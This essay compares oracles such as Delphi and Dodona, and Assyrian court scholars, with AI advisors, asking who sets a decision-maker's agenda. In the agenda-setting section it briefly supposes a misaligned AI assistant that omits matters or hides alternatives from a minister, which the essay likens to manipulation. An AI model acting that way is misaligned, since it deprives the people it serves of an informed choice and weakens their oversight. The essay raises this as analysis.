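# Setting a leader's agenda: AI advisors in constant use compared with oracles consulted on occasion

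## Oracles, AI advisors and what agenda-setting means

In the ancient Mediterranean, an oracle was a shrine or a medium through which people believed a god answered questions. An AI advisor is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that a leader or their staff use for information, drafting or advice. Some officials now take hard decisions to AI advisors, as rulers once took them to oracles, but the two differ in how a consultation starts.

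In the fourth century BC the Athenian assembly voted to send three men to Delphi, one from the city's Council and two from the citizens at large, to put a question to the god Apollo. The assembly had decided what they would ask before they left. No ancient writer describes a whole day of consultation, but Scott (2014), in *Delphi*, pieces one together from sources of different dates. Envoys arrived some days early. On the day, they washed in spring water, bought a sacrificial cake, joined a queue ordered by strict rules of precedence, and waited to hear whether a goat had shuddered when the priests sprinkled it with cold water. Apollo would answer nobody unless it had. When their turn came, the envoys went into the temple, made another sacrifice, put their question, received a reply and started for home.

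Now suppose a minister today has an AI assistant with access to her mail, her diary and the department's papers. By seven in the morning, without being asked, it has listed four matters that need her attention, in order, with a paragraph on each. It has also suggested three possible replies to a letter from a regional governor and noted that one item cannot wait beyond noon. Nobody in her office chose which matters to include, and she starts with the one at the top.

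### Oracle, seer and court scholar

The medium at Delphi was a priestess called the Pythia, a local woman who held the post for life. Historians still argue about how she reached her inspired state and how far the priests around her shaped the words visitors received, but the outward arrangement is clearer. A petitioner (a person, ruler or city with a question for an oracle) had to travel to her, and she spoke in reply. Scott finds that petitioners rarely asked her outright what the future held, and that most asked about a choice they already faced or which god to pray to first.

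Many Greek diviners had no shrine. A diviner was anyone who read the will of the gods or the future from signs, such as the flight of birds, the liver of a sheep or the positions of the stars. The seer (*mantis*) moved from city to city and served generals and statesmen as a personal adviser. Flower's *The Iamidae* describes two sacrifices that a seer on campaign performed before a battle. In camp he examined the victim's liver. At the battle line he cut an animal's throat and watched how it moved and how the blood ran. Unlike a priest, whose standing came from his office, a seer had to keep being right, and a successful one could gain great prestige. After the Spartan admiral Lysander captured the Athenian fleet in 405 BC, he put up a statue of his seer, Agias, beside his own at Delphi, and the travel writer Pausanias later credited Agias with the capture.

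A general with a seer in his camp did not have to wait for a sacred day. Kings in the Near East had even closer advisors in their court scholars, diviners in permanent service who reported signs without waiting to be asked. Hundreds of letters, queries and reports survive from Nineveh, the Assyrian capital in what is now northern Iraq. According to Oracc's *Knowledge and Power in the Neo-Assyrian Empire* (2007), scholars of the seventh century BC used these texts to advise the royal family on omens, the stars and medicine, often with a direct effect on politics.

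### The Delphic calendar

The Pythia gave answers on one day a month, probably the seventh, and none in winter, when the Greeks held that Apollo was away. Scott counts nine such days a year, while other historians put the season at eight months. The evidence is thin. *The Days for Consulting the Delphic Oracle* (Parke, 1943) traces most of it to a single passage of Plutarch, the essayist who served as a priest at Delphi in the first century AD. Plutarch wrote that monthly consultations were fairly recent and that the Pythia had previously given answers only once a year, on the god's birthday. Elsewhere he says that Apollo stayed away for three months, which leaves nine months for consultations.

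Scholars have disagreed about when the monthly sessions began. W. R. Halliday proposed a middle period in which the oracle was open every day except a few forbidden ones. Parke objected that Plutarch knew of only two arrangements, the yearly and the monthly. Halliday's literary evidence was a story that Alexander the Great arrived on a forbidden day, but Parke thought the story silly and apocryphal.

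The gaps between sessions matter more than whether there were eight or nine a year. A city whose trouble began the day after a session had to wait a month. If it missed the last session before winter, it waited four months, or five if there were only eight sessions. Under an agreement of 402 BC between Delphi and Phaselis, a city in Asia Minor, an official inquiry cost a little over seven drachmas, roughly ten times the private rate. The private rate was itself about two days' pay for an Athenian juryman, and the journey cost extra. Scott infers that people considered whether a matter deserved the trip. He also thinks the delay was useful because it gave a divided community longer to argue.

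Athens had the privilege of consulting Delphi near the front of the queue, but does not seem to have used it much. Texts and inscriptions record 28 consultations by the city up to 300 BC. They preserve 14 responses that historians tend to accept from the century and a half between the end of the Persian Wars and the death of Alexander, which is fewer than one a decade. Some records are lost, so the real number may well be higher, but it would have to be far higher for Delphi to look like a routine part of Athenian government.

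Other kinds of divination were easier to obtain than a consultation with the Pythia. Greeks could go to other oracles or hire a seer in the street of any large city, and Delphi itself may have offered a quicker consultation by drawing lots, though scholars dispute this. Comparing AI advisors with the Pythia alone therefore exaggerates how rarely Greeks could consult a diviner.

### What an AI advisor is, and where it sits

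A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. With access to files, email or the web, it can also look things up, draft documents and carry out multi-step tasks.

Such a model can fit into a leader's work in three ways. In the simplest, the leader types a question and reads the answer. This is most like petitioning an oracle at a shrine, except that the leader can ask another question within seconds, and no assembly has to agree on the wording first.

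The leader's staff may use the model instead. An aide asks it for a two-page summary of a two-hundred-page report, corrects a few sentences and sends the summary to the leader under her own name. The leader has not consulted a model and may not know that the aide used one.

The model may instead start the conversation itself, as in the minister's office, with a morning list, an alert during a meeting, or a suggested next question at the end of an answer. Usually somebody has given a standing instruction ("tell me each day what needs attention"), so in one sense a human did ask. But the instruction specifies only the kind of item to send, and the software chooses the actual items every morning.

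One system can do all of this in a single day. If it keeps a record of past exchanges, it can also tailor what it writes to a particular person, using details such as which arguments she accepted last month or how far down a page she reads.

### Power over what gets decided

Agenda-setting is influence over which matters, questions and options a decision-maker considers, as distinct from influence over the answer. The idea owes much to a dispute among American political scientists. In 1961 Robert Dahl published *Who Governs?*, a study of New Haven, Connecticut, in which he looked for power in actual decisions by asking who got a policy through against opposition, who vetoed one, and who started one that nobody opposed. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, replied that this method captures only one of two forms of power. A person also has power if he reinforces beliefs and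 procedures that "keep certain issues out of the public domain", and when he does this very well, researchers have no decision to study.

Their best illustration comes from the city Dahl studied. Dahl observed that a citizens' commission there had neither initiated proposals nor vetoed any of the mayor's, and concluded that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the commission could have had the same record if it were so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it might dislike, so counting decisions is not enough to show whether it was weak or powerful.

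They also did not think that the second face of power requires a plot. People who dominate a town may be unaware of it because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. The same applies to software, where intentions are hard to establish. An assistant might leave the governor's letter off the minister's list because a staff member set the assistant up carelessly, or because its training left it poor at judging urgency. It might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. These causes call for very different remedies, but in each case the letter is missing from the minister's list.

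Bachrach and Baratz named the practice "nondecision-making" in a second article, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), where they also defined power more strictly. Power in this strict sense exists only where two parties want different things and one gives way because he fears a penalty. They imagine a sentry who orders a stranger to halt. If the stranger stops because he is afraid of the gun, the sentry has exercised power. If the stranger is a soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries, the relation is authority.

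Under this scheme, a city that consulted Apollo because it trusted him was submitting to authority. An AI advisor that can threaten nobody has influence at most. An advisor that hides an alternative from a leader is harder to classify. Bachrach and Baratz hold that a person under power must understand the alternatives he faces, and they class manipulation with force because the manipulated person has no real choice to make. Hiding an alternative from a leader therefore falls somewhere near manipulation.

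They studied communities in which groups want different things. Agenda-setting as defined above is broader in one respect, because it can happen without conflict. An aide who shares all of the minister's goals still sets part of her agenda when he decides what goes into the folder.

### Five steps

For a single decision-maker this influence divides into five steps. Suppose the minister is responsible for an old dam.

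1. Raising the matter. An engineer writes to report a crack, and the letter either reaches the minister or stays in a file. A matter, option or fact that never reaches the decision-maker is an omission. Omissions can happen later on as well, but this is the most complete kind, since she cannot ask about a crack she has never heard of.

2. Wording the question. "Should we spend forty million on repairs?" and "How do we keep the valley safe?" can both begin from the engineer's letter. The first makes the minister think about money and invites a yes or a no. The second lets in answers that have nothing to do with concrete.

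3. Listing the options. The options list is the set of alternatives put before a decision-maker: repair the dam, replace it, lower the water level, move the village below it. The list may or may not mention the status quo, which is what continues if she takes no decision. If it does not, she may forget that leaving the crack alone is also a choice, with costs of its own.

4. Showing the evidence. Somebody selects from the engineer's forty pages, and somebody decides whether the minister reads that the dam has a one per cent chance of failing this year or a ninety-nine per cent chance of holding. Those are the same fact. Presenting the same facts in a way that makes some considerations weigh more is framing, and it works on the wording of the question as well as on the evidence.

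5. Timing the decision. The matter can come up before the budget closes or after it, with a week to think or with an hour. Delay may settle it altogether: if the spring floods arrive first, the status quo has won without anyone choosing it.

These steps rarely happen in order, and a problem at a late step can send everyone back to the start, such as finding that the evidence concerns a different dam. But early steps limit later ones. Nobody gathers figures on moving the village if that option was never listed. An adviser who had no part in these steps can still influence the answer by telling the minister to repair the dam.

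The claim to be tested is that oracles influenced the answer, while AI advisors can influence all five steps. The two opening scenes show its appeal. Athens chose the matter and worded the question before its envoys set out, whereas the minister's assistant did both before she had sat down. A stronger version is that divination as a whole offers almost no precedent for this sort of influence. That version must also account for many diviners besides the Pythia, including the seer in the general's tent, the scholar who wrote unprompted to the Assyrian king, and the Roman augur, a priest who read signs in the sky and could stop an assembly from going ahead. For AI advisors, the word "can" refers to what the software makes possible. How much of their agenda leaders and their staff actually hand over to it is a separate, empirical question.

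## Who decided what an oracle was asked

Three Athenians travelled to Delphi to ask Apollo about a tract of land near Eleusis, west of Athens. The land belonged to Demeter and her daughter Kore, the goddesses of the great sanctuary there, and farmers had begun to plough some of it. It ran up to the territory of Megara, and Athens and Megara had quarrelled over its edges since the 430s. In the Athenian year 352/1 BC the assembly passed a decree on how to put the matter to Apollo, and much of the inscribed stone survives.

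### The decree on the sacred land

De Martinis (2017), in *Decreto concernente la terra sacra del santuario di Eleusi*, separates two linked issues in the decree. One was where the boundary ran, and the other was whether Athens should rent out the already cultivated land beside it or leave it fallow. The assembly asked Delphi only about the renting. It gave the boundary, the part of the quarrel most likely to start a war, to a commission that was to sit in Athens with the priests of Eleusis present and decide without favour or enmity. Editors restore the commission's membership as ten ordinary citizens and five members of the Council.

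To prepare for Delphi, the Council's secretary took two matching strips of tin. On one he asked whether it was better for the Athenian people to rent out the cultivated land and spend the money on a portico and repairs for the sanctuary. On the other he asked whether it was better to leave the same land untilled for the goddesses. In front of the assembly, the chairman rolled up the strips, wrapped them in wool and dropped them into a bronze jar. Treasurers brought a gold jar and a silver jar down from the Acropolis. The chairman shook the bronze jar, drew out one strip and put it in the gold jar, then put the other in the silver jar. Another official closed both jars with the public seal, and any citizen who wished could add his own. The treasurers then took the jars back to the Acropolis.

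The envoys were to ask only whether the Athenians should follow the writing in the gold jar or the silver one. A damaged list at the foot of the stone still names one of them, Eudidaktos, from the district of Lamptrai. The boundary commission was due to start in midwinter, when Delphi was closed, so the envoys probably had to wait until early spring for an answer. When they came home, officials were to fetch the jars and read Apollo's reply and both strips aloud to the assembly, which would act on the strip the god had picked. According to Philochorus, an Athenian historian writing a few decades later, Apollo preferred the land untilled.

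In the Greek text that De Martinis prints, the treasurers store the jars on the Acropolis and the envoys leave for Delphi without them. The Pythia therefore had nothing to handle or open, and only two replies to choose from. Some modern accounts differ from this text. Lisa Maurizio, for example, writes in Driediger-Murphy and Eidinow's *Ancient Divination and Experience* (2019) that the envoys carried the jars to Delphi for the Pythia to choose between.

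She could not have steered the result either. Suppose she favoured gold and named it with probability *p*. If the chairman shook the bronze jar fairly, the "rent" strip was equally likely to be in either jar, so its chance of winning was *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2, which is one half whatever *p* is. An unbeliever would say the Athenians had arranged a coin toss, while a believer would say they had consulted the one party who could see inside a sealed jar. Either way, a priest at Delphi who wanted to help one side in Athens would not have known which answer to arrange.

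The same secrecy protected the reply on the journey home. Greeks worried about what envoys might do with a response, and the poet Theognis had called it impious to alter one. An envoy who lied about this reply would not have known which option his lie favoured. Not every city read responses in public. At Sparta each of the two kings appointed two officials to consult Delphi, and the kings kept the texts of the responses, as Flower notes in *Understanding Delphi through Tibet* (2018).

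So Athens chose the matter, the wording and the alternatives, though "Athens" is a loose name for the people who did this. The assembly could vote only on business that the Council had already placed before it, and an individual citizen proposed each decree. The top of this stone, which should give the proposer's name, is missing, but the text mentions an earlier decree on the subject by a man called Philocrates. Whoever drafted the motion limited the options to two, so Apollo could not recommend giving the land to Megara, or renting it out and spending the money on ships.

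One damaged word leaves some doubt about how bold the proposal was. Some editors, including De Martinis, restore it so that the land for rent lay outside the boundary, and others so that it lay inside. If the land lay inside, the Athenians were asking whether they might rent out the goddesses' own ground.

### Shortlists that petitioners brought with them

The historian Hugh Bowden has argued that by the middle of the fourth century this was how Athens normally consulted Delphi. Philochorus and another historian, Androtion, both mention the decision but not the jars, and Bowden infers that their readers already knew the procedure. He adds that so much public sealing and reading suited a democracy. Maurizio answers that writers leave out details for many reasons, and that no other recorded consultation of Delphi looks like this one. In her view the Athenians invented the procedure for an unusually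 dangerous dispute. So few Athenian consultations are on record that nobody can rule out Bowden's view, but he infers a custom from a single example.

Petitioners did bring ready-made lists on other occasions. In 508/7 BC the reformer Cleisthenes divided the citizens of Athens into ten new tribes, each to be named after a hero. The Athenians submitted a hundred names and the Pythia picked ten. She could choose among about seventeen trillion combinations, but only of heroes on the list. An oracle could therefore have great influence over an answer without setting the agenda.

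In a story told by Plutarch, the Thessalians of northern Greece wanted Apollo to choose their king and sent roasted beans to Delphi, each marked with a candidate's name. Aleuas, a young man whose father had kept him down, was not among the candidates, but his uncle secretly added a bean for him. The Pythia drew it. The father protested that he had never entered the boy, so the Thessalians sent again to check for a mistake. She confirmed her choice, saying she meant the red-haired one, whom Archedice bore. Plutarch was writing about six hundred years later, to illustrate family affection, so the story is poor evidence for how Thessaly got its kings. It does show that a Greek author understood that a man could affect the god's choice by adding a candidate.

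Maurizio counts these as the only three attested cases in which the Pythia chose among lots or listed names, and the petitioners supplied the materials in all three. She uses them to argue against a common theory that Delphi kept its own beans or pebbles for yes-or-no answers.

### What the catalogues record

Three vivid cases may not be typical. In *The Delphic Oracle* (1978), the American classicist Joseph Fontenrose tried to collect every response that ancient sources attribute to Delphi and sort them by reliability. He called 75 historical, meaning that a source from roughly the same time reports them. He called a much larger group quasi-historical, meaning that they belong to historical times but only later writers report them. He classed the rest as legendary or fictitious.

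Raphals, a historian who compares Greek and Chinese divination, put the historical and quasi-historical responses into a searchable table and gave most of them a topic. Counting her labels for the 75 historical entries gives these totals:

| Type of question | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cult (gods, temples, festivals, sacred land) | 48 | Magnesia, on a new festival for Artemis |
| War | 7 | Sparta, on fighting Athens in 431 BC |
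| Government, including colonies | 7 | Paros, on founding a colony |
| Wellbeing | 6 | Athens, on which god to pray to after a portent |
| Personal | 2 | A husband, on having children |
| Other | 2 | The emperor Hadrian, on where Homer was born |
| No type given | 3 | Chaerephon, on whether anyone was wiser than Socrates |

Nearly two-thirds of the entries concern cult, and fewer than one in five concern war or government. But "cult" can cover a good deal of politics. Raphals includes in it both the sacred land and a Spartan king's question about breaking a truce.

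Survival has also skewed the sample. Cities tended to carve religious regulations on stone, which lasts, so a consultation about a new festival was more likely to enter Fontenrose's historical class than one about a private worry or a secret plan. Because of his rule about dates, the earliest entry in that class is from the 430s BC, which leaves out the centuries when Delphi was supposedly most important politically. The table is also better evidence for answers than for questions, because Raphals infers the topic from the response where no ancient source gives the question.

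The quasi-historical entries are very different. More than thirty concern colonies, compared with two in the historical class, and many more concern plagues, tyrants and lost battles. They also include the famous riddles, such as the promise to King Croesus of Lydia that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. The empire turned out to be his own. Herodotus wrote that down about a century after Croesus fell. Several modern scholars treat such responses as products of storytelling, because by then storytellers knew how the war had ended and could invent a response to match.

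Scholars still disagree about whether the Pythia spoke in riddles. Flower lists Fontenrose among those who reject the idea, and Robert Parker, Maurizio and Jennifer Larson among those prepared to accept that she sometimes did. The philosopher Heraclitus remarked around 500 BC, well before Herodotus, that the god at Delphi neither speaks outright nor hides his meaning but gives a sign. Even the historical class includes one response with a double meaning. Callistratus, an Athenian politician in exile under a death sentence, learned from Delphi that if he went home he would get the benefit of the laws. He went, and the Athenians executed him. The orator Lycurgus told the story within a generation.

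Whether riddles like the one Croesus is said to have received are genuine matters less than one might expect to the question of who set the agenda. An ambiguous reply gives the petitioner something to argue over afterwards, but Croesus had still picked the war himself.

### Everyday questions on lead

Plutarch believed that the questions people brought to Delphi had changed. In one of his dialogues, a speaker lists what people ask in his own peaceful times: whether to marry, make a voyage or lend money. The most important questions from cities are about crops, herds and public health. The speaker supposes that in the old days powerful states and kings came with ambitious plans, and nobody asked the god about buying a slave.

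From the late sixth century BC, people at Dodona, a sanctuary of Zeus in north-western Greece, scratched their questions to the god on thin strips of lead. Archaeologists have found thousands of them. Bowden and Eidinow (2026), in *The Lost 'Instructions for Use' of the Dodonaean Lamellae*, estimate that fewer than two per cent of the questions are political. About one petitioner in five asked about marrying. Only three questions deal directly with an alliance between states or peace within a state. Knäpper (2024), in *Domination through Knowledge*, likewise finds that cities and kings rarely appear.

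Dodona now supplies nearly nine-tenths of the consultations known from inscriptions, and about thirty times as many usable texts as Delphi. This is partly because its tablets were made of lead, which survives well. At Lebadeia, another Greek oracle, everyone who consulted the god had to leave a written tablet about what they had seen and heard, but none has been found. The Dodona tablets are better evidence of who did the asking, because they preserve questions, while the Delphic record mostly preserves answers. However, they cannot show how often cities consulted other oracles, and they do not prove Plutarch wrong about Delphi, which may have drawn a grander clientele.

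Petitioners almost always wrote the strips themselves or had a companion do it. Bowden and Eidinow consider this beyond dispute because the strips contain so many dialects, hands and levels of Greek. Most people asked either whether it was better to do a certain thing or which gods they should pray to in order to get what they wanted. The people of Dodona once asked whether the god was sending a storm because of some man's impurity, so they already had a possible cause in mind. Among the travellers in *A Catalogue and Summary of Published Questions by Individuals and Responses*, sea voyages are the most common subject, and most wanted to know whether the trip would be worth making.

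A few petitioners did not name the matter and asked only whether it would be better to do "what I have in mind". Bowden and Eidinow think there was no room on the lead to explain a complicated plan, or that the plan was still half-formed, though the wording may look like an attempt to keep a secret from the priests. Zeus could read the petitioner's mind, but a human adviser would have had to ask what the plan was, and might then have suggested a different one.

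### Questions worded to get the right answer

People who controlled the wording of a question could use it to seek approval for a plan they already had. In 431 BC, according to Thucydides, the Spartans had already resolved that Athens had broken their treaty when they asked Apollo whether they would do well to go to war. Thucydides writes that "it is said" the god told them they would win if they fought with all their strength, and that he would help whether they called on him or not. Scholars still argue over whether the response is authentic. If it is, Delphi gave a powerful endorsement to a war that was Sparta's own idea.

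Xenophon describes making a decision himself before he consulted an oracle about it. In 401 BC a friend invited him to join Cyrus, a Persian prince who was raising an army of Greek mercenaries. Cyrus had helped Sparta against Athens, so Socrates warned Xenophon, an Athenian, that the city might hold the connection against him, and advised him to consult Delphi. Xenophon asked Apollo which gods he should sacrifice and pray to in order to make the journey he had in mind successfully and come home safe, and Apollo named them. When Xenophon reported this, Socrates told him off for not first asking whether it was better to go or to stay. Xenophon had decided that himself and asked only how to travel well. Socrates added that since he had put the question that way, he had better do what the god said.

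Socrates noticed that Xenophon's question left out the status quo. Staying in Athens was a real alternative, but no answer could have recommended it. Still, the question followed one of the two patterns that people constantly used at Dodona, and many of them had presumably made up their minds too. Xenophon seems to have remembered the lesson. In *Ways and Means*, a pamphlet on the Athenian economy that he wrote in the 350s, he advised the city to ask Dodona and Delphi whether his proposals were a good idea, and to ask which gods it should honour only if the gods approved.

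Agesipolis, a young king of Sparta, was more calculating. In 388 BC he was preparing to invade Argos. The Argives habitually declared a sacred truce whenever a Spartan army approached, whether or not the festival was due, and a pious king could not lightly ignore one. According to Xenophon's *Hellenica*, Agesipolis first went to Olympia and asked Zeus whether he could properly refuse a truce that the Argives claimed dishonestly. Zeus indicated that he could. Agesipolis then went straight to Delphi and, instead of repeating the question, asked Apollo whether he agreed with his father, Zeus.

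The question to Apollo left out the facts about Argos, so the oracle could object only by having Apollo publicly contradict his father, Zeus. Apollo agreed with Zeus, and the army marched. On its first evening in Argive territory there was an earthquake, which most of the soldiers took as a signal to go home. Agesipolis replied that an earthquake before the invasion would have been a warning, but one afterwards was encouragement. He eventually turned back after lightning struck his camp and a sacrificed animal's liver was found to be missing a lobe. He had steered two oracles through the wording of his questions, but he had no such control over signs he had not asked for.

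### Where the oracle had room

Some questions gave the oracle much more room in how it answered. Poseidonius of Halicarnassus asked Delphi what it would be best for him and his descendants to do, which could not be answered with a simple yes or no. A man at Dodona asked all at once whether he should marry, whether he would have children to look after him, and whether to live in Athens and become a citizen. A petitioner who asked "which gods?" was also inviting the oracle to supply the options. Responses could also go further than the question. In the third century BC, Mnesiepes of Paros consulted Delphi about a shrine for the poet Archilochus. Maurizio, drawing on work by Rebecca Sinos, points out that two of the three responses he received begin by echoing his own proposal and then add further instructions.

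Consultations may also have involved more conversation than the tidy texts show. Maurizio makes this case from the Azande of central Africa, whose divination the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard studied closely in the early twentieth century. In a later documentary, a man named Banda asks a diviner whether his sick wife will die. The diviner rubs a piece of wood against a board and reads a "yes" when it sticks. After putting Banda's question to the board, the diviner adds another, asking whether witchcraft caused her illness, and the answer is yes. Banda then asks whether she will recover if they find the witch, and before long he has another diviner test whether his second wife is to blame.

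The diviner changed the agenda in one sentence. Banda came about a death and left looking for a culprit. A record of only the result would read like a reply to a man who had asked about witchcraft. The Azande case does not show what happened in Apollo's temple, and a city's envoys with fixed instructions were less free than Banda to follow a new suggestion. But it is a serious possibility that private visitors to Delphi and Dodona were redirected in the same way, because the surviving texts are of a kind that would not show it.

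### Whether to ask at all

Someone first had to decide to take a matter to a diviner. The *Zuo zhuan*, a Chinese chronicle that most scholars date to the fourth century BC, describes such a decision in its entry for the eleventh year of Duke Huan (701 BC). A commander from the southern state of Chu learned that several enemies were about to combine against him. One of his officers, Dou Lian, proposed a night attack on the nearest camp before the others arrived. The commander considered sending for more troops, and after Dou Lian talked him out of it, he wanted to divine about the attack. Dou Lian answered that people divine to settle doubts and have no reason to divine when they have no doubt. They attacked without divining and won.

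Readers often quote the line as a maxim about the limits of divination. In the story, it is also clever advice from an interested party. The commander plainly had doubts, but Dou Lian treated his own certainty as the army's and so kept the decision away from the diviners.

Greek cities made the same choice each time they decided whether to send envoys to Delphi. They also usually debated the facts at home, since the envoys carried a question and not the evidence behind it. Delphi's calendar could delay a decision, and Knäpper notes that priests controlled entry to a sanctuary and the conduct of its rites. The Pythia had the most influence over the options when petitioners asked her to name a god or a sacrifice, unless she ignored the question and raised something else, as she does in a number of stories. This influence mattered because cities spent a great deal of money on cult, and most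 of their recorded consultations with her concerned it. On war, law and land, the people who drafted the question usually set the agenda. In Athens these were the Council and the proposer of a motion. Elsewhere it could be a king such as Agesipolis, who could use Apollo's agreement to settle an argument he had started himself.

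## Oracles and court scholars who raised matters unasked

In the 510s BC the Alcmaeonids, a rich Athenian family in exile, wanted to overthrow Hippias, the tyrant of Athens. They had already tried to fight their way home and failed. According to Herodotus, in *Histories* 5.63, they then settled at Delphi and paid the Pythia to tell every Spartan who consulted her, whether on private or public business, to set Athens free.

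The Spartans had come about other things, and they had formal ties of hospitality with Hippias's family. But they heard the same words at every consultation, and they decided that a god's wishes ranked above men's. They sent an army by sea under Anchimolios. Hippias's family cut down the trees on the plain of Phaleron, where the army landed, and brought in a thousand Thessalian horsemen, who killed Anchimolios and drove the survivors back to their ships. Sparta tried again with a larger force under King Cleomenes, and in 510 BC Hippias left Athens.

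If the Alcmaeonids did bribe the Pythia, they paid her to put a matter on Sparta's agenda, although petitioners normally raised matters themselves. Cleomenes later corrupted the oracle in a more ordinary way, by fixing the answer to a question the Spartans had chosen. They asked whether his fellow king Demaratus was really his father's son, and Herodotus says that an ally of Cleomenes at Delphi persuaded the Pythia to answer no.

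### Who gained from the "free Athens" story

Herodotus attributes the bribery story to the Athenians, and later credits the Alcmaeonids with liberating Athens if they really were the ones who persuaded the Pythia. The story let the Alcmaeonids claim that they had freed the city. It also suited the Spartans, who soon regretted their part in the liberation, because being deceived looked better than having miscalculated. Herodotus reports that they were furious when they learned of the plot, both because they had driven out their own friends and because the Athenians showed no gratitude.

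Sparta may not have needed much persuading. A treatise on the Athenian constitution from Aristotle's school gives as much weight to Hippias's friendship with Argos, Sparta's old enemy, as to the oracle. The Alcmaeonids also did not need a bribe to be popular at Delphi, because they held the contract to rebuild Apollo's temple and had given it a marble front when the contract required only ordinary stone. The payment is therefore the weakest part of the story. The repeated instruction is easier to believe, since Raphals's table lists it in Fontenrose's quasi-historical class but without the bracket that marks responses he thought not genuine.

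A later case rests on better evidence, because Thucydides, who recorded the oracle's message, was alive at the time. King Pleistoanax of Sparta went into exile in the 440s BC, suspected of taking a bribe to withdraw from Athenian territory. Thucydides reports that the king's enemies accused him and his brother of getting the Pythia to tell one Spartan delegation after another to bring home the seed of the demigod son of Zeus. The demigod was Heracles, from whom the Spartan kings claimed descent, so the seed meant Pleistoanax. If the Spartans refused, they would plough with a silver ploughshare, which probably meant famine prices for grain. They brought him home with dances and sacrifices. Fontenrose counts this response, dated to 427 BC, as historical, though the bribing of the Pythia is again only an accusation.

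Both stories depend on repetition. A Spartan who asked about his harvest and heard about Athens might have ignored the answer. But when several people had asked about unrelated things and heard the same answer, it must have looked as if the god was insisting. The Spartans could not tell whether the god was insisting or the priestess was following instructions, because the words would have been the same.

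### Battus asks about his voice

The other famous case is the founding of Cyrene, a Greek city in what is now Libya, by settlers from the island of Thera around 630 BC. Herodotus tells the story twice because the Therans and the Cyreneans told it differently.

In the Theran version, King Grinnos brought a great sacrifice to Delphi and, as Herodotus puts it, was consulting the oracle about other matters when the Pythia told him to found a city in Libya. Grinnos said he was too old and pointed to a younger man in his party, Battus. Nobody on Thera knew where Libya was, so they did nothing. Seven years of drought followed. When the Therans asked Delphi for help, the Pythia repeated the command, and this time they looked for a guide. They hired Corobius, a dealer in purple dye whom the wind had once blown to an island off the Libyan coast.

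In the version from Cyrene that Herodotus records, Battus went to Delphi himself to ask about his speech impediment. The Pythia said that he had come for a voice, but that Apollo was sending him to settle Libya. Battus objected that he had asked about something else and that the order was impossible, since he had neither the power nor the men. He walked out while she was repeating it. Things then went badly on Thera, and when the islanders asked why, the Pythia told them they would do better if they helped Battus to found Cyrene, so they gave him two ships.

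There are good reasons to suspect that the story was invented. *Battos* sounds like the Greek word for stammering, so a storyteller could have got the speech impediment from the name. Herodotus thought it was the Libyan word for "king" and that the man originally had another name. Fontenrose marked the responses to Grinnos and those about Battus's voice as not genuine. The responses also follow a stock plot in which people consult the oracle about something else and end up founding a colony. In Raphals's table, Myscellus of Rhype asks about having children and is told to found Croton, while some Boeotians and Megarians ask about a plague and also end up founding a colony. If a city's founder had never wanted to go, its people could credit Apollo with the founding, which was more flattering than attributing it to hunger or a quarrel at home.

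A marble slab from Cyrene carries a decree giving citizenship to Therans and, below it, a text presented as the original settlers' agreement. According to this text, Thera resolved to send Battus because Apollo "spontaneously declared" that he and the Therans should settle Cyrene. IGCyr, an online edition of the region's Greek inscriptions, dates the slab to about 375–360 BC. Scholars first took the agreement for a forgery, but according to World History Encyclopedia, many, though not all, now accept it as a copy of a seventh-century text.

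Even a genuine text would not settle what the Pythia said. The agreement took one son from each family and punished refusal with death, including for a father who hid his son. People imposing such terms had good reason to say that the idea came from a god. The slab is better evidence of what Greeks thought possible, since it shows that by the fourth century at the latest, an official document could treat an unasked command from Apollo as a respectable origin for a public decision.

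An outsider may have used the oracle again two generations later. Cyrene was offering land to attract settlers, and Herodotus says that the Pythia urged all Greeks to go, warning that anyone who arrived after the land had been divided would regret it. He does not say that Cyrene asked her to do this, but she was passing on the city's invitation to people who had presumably come to Delphi for other reasons.

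In every one of these stories, somebody first had to go to Delphi. Raphals labels two responses "spontaneous", one to the Spartan lawgiver Lycurgus and one to Cypselus, the future tyrant of Corinth. Fontenrose rejected both responses, and in Herodotus each man was already visiting the oracle. The Pythia could raise a new subject with a visitor, but she had no way to start a conversation or follow one up. When Grinnos ignored her, she had to wait seven years for the Therans to come back.

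### Forty-five experts at court

The court scholars of Assyria did not have to wait to be consulted. They served Esarhaddon, who came to the throne at the end of 681 BC, and his son Ashurbanipal. Both kings believed that the gods sent them messages through eclipses, thunder, birds and much else. Radner's *The Assyrian King and His Scholars* describes a staff list drawn up soon after Assyria invaded Egypt in 671 BC. It names seven astrologers, nine exorcists, five diviners who read the organs of sacrificed animals, nine physicians and six lamenters, whose chants soothed angry gods. It then lists three bird-watchers, of a kind typical of Syria and Anatolia, and six Egyptian scribes and ritual experts.

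Robson (2019), in *Ancient Knowledge Networks*, puts the surviving letters, queries and astrological reports from Assyrian court scholars at about 1,500, nearly all from roughly 680 to 650 BC, or about one a week. The king must have heard from his scholars more often than that, because only part of the correspondence survives, as Radner stresses, and scholars at court could also speak to him in person. He expected to be able to reach them. Oracc's *Assyrian scholarly professions* mentions an exorcist, Nabu-nadin-shumi, who apologised to Esarhaddon for being out of contact in Kalhu, about thirty kilometres from Nineveh.

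Scholars did not all have the same access. An essay on the website Brewminate describes an inner circle with considerable power, mostly from a few established Assyrian families and living at or near the court, and a wider network that included scholars further away.

Many of the court scholars' letters were replies. *What the king, my lord, said* (Misiewicz, 2013) takes its title from the phrase scholars often used to introduce the king's question before answering it. When somebody saw a raven drop something into a building, Esarhaddon apparently asked what it meant, and the astrologer Balasi sent him a selection of bird omens. The incident was a sign of profit. The king could question his scholars, ask for the relevant passages and write to a second scholar if the first did not satisfy him. But a great many reports told him about something he had not asked about and may not have seen.

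### How an omen became advice

A standard report is only a few lines long. Ancient History Sourcebook's *The Reports of the Magicians & Astrologers of Nineveh & Babylon* reprints one in which a scholar called Bullutu writes that when the moon appears on the first day of the month there will be silence and the land will be satisfied, and that when the day is as long as it should be there will be a long reign. (Modern editors prefer "reliable speech" to "silence".) The report contains only these two omens and his name, so it reassures the king but gives him nothing to act on.

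Bullutu was quoting from *Enuma Anu Enlil*, the collection of omens that astrologers worked from. Its seventy-odd clay tablets pair possible events in the sky with what they foretell. The scholar matched what he had seen to an entry. If the sign was threatening, he had to work out whom it threatened. Under the rules for eclipses, the month, the day and the part of the moon in shadow each indicated a country. He could then recommend a response.

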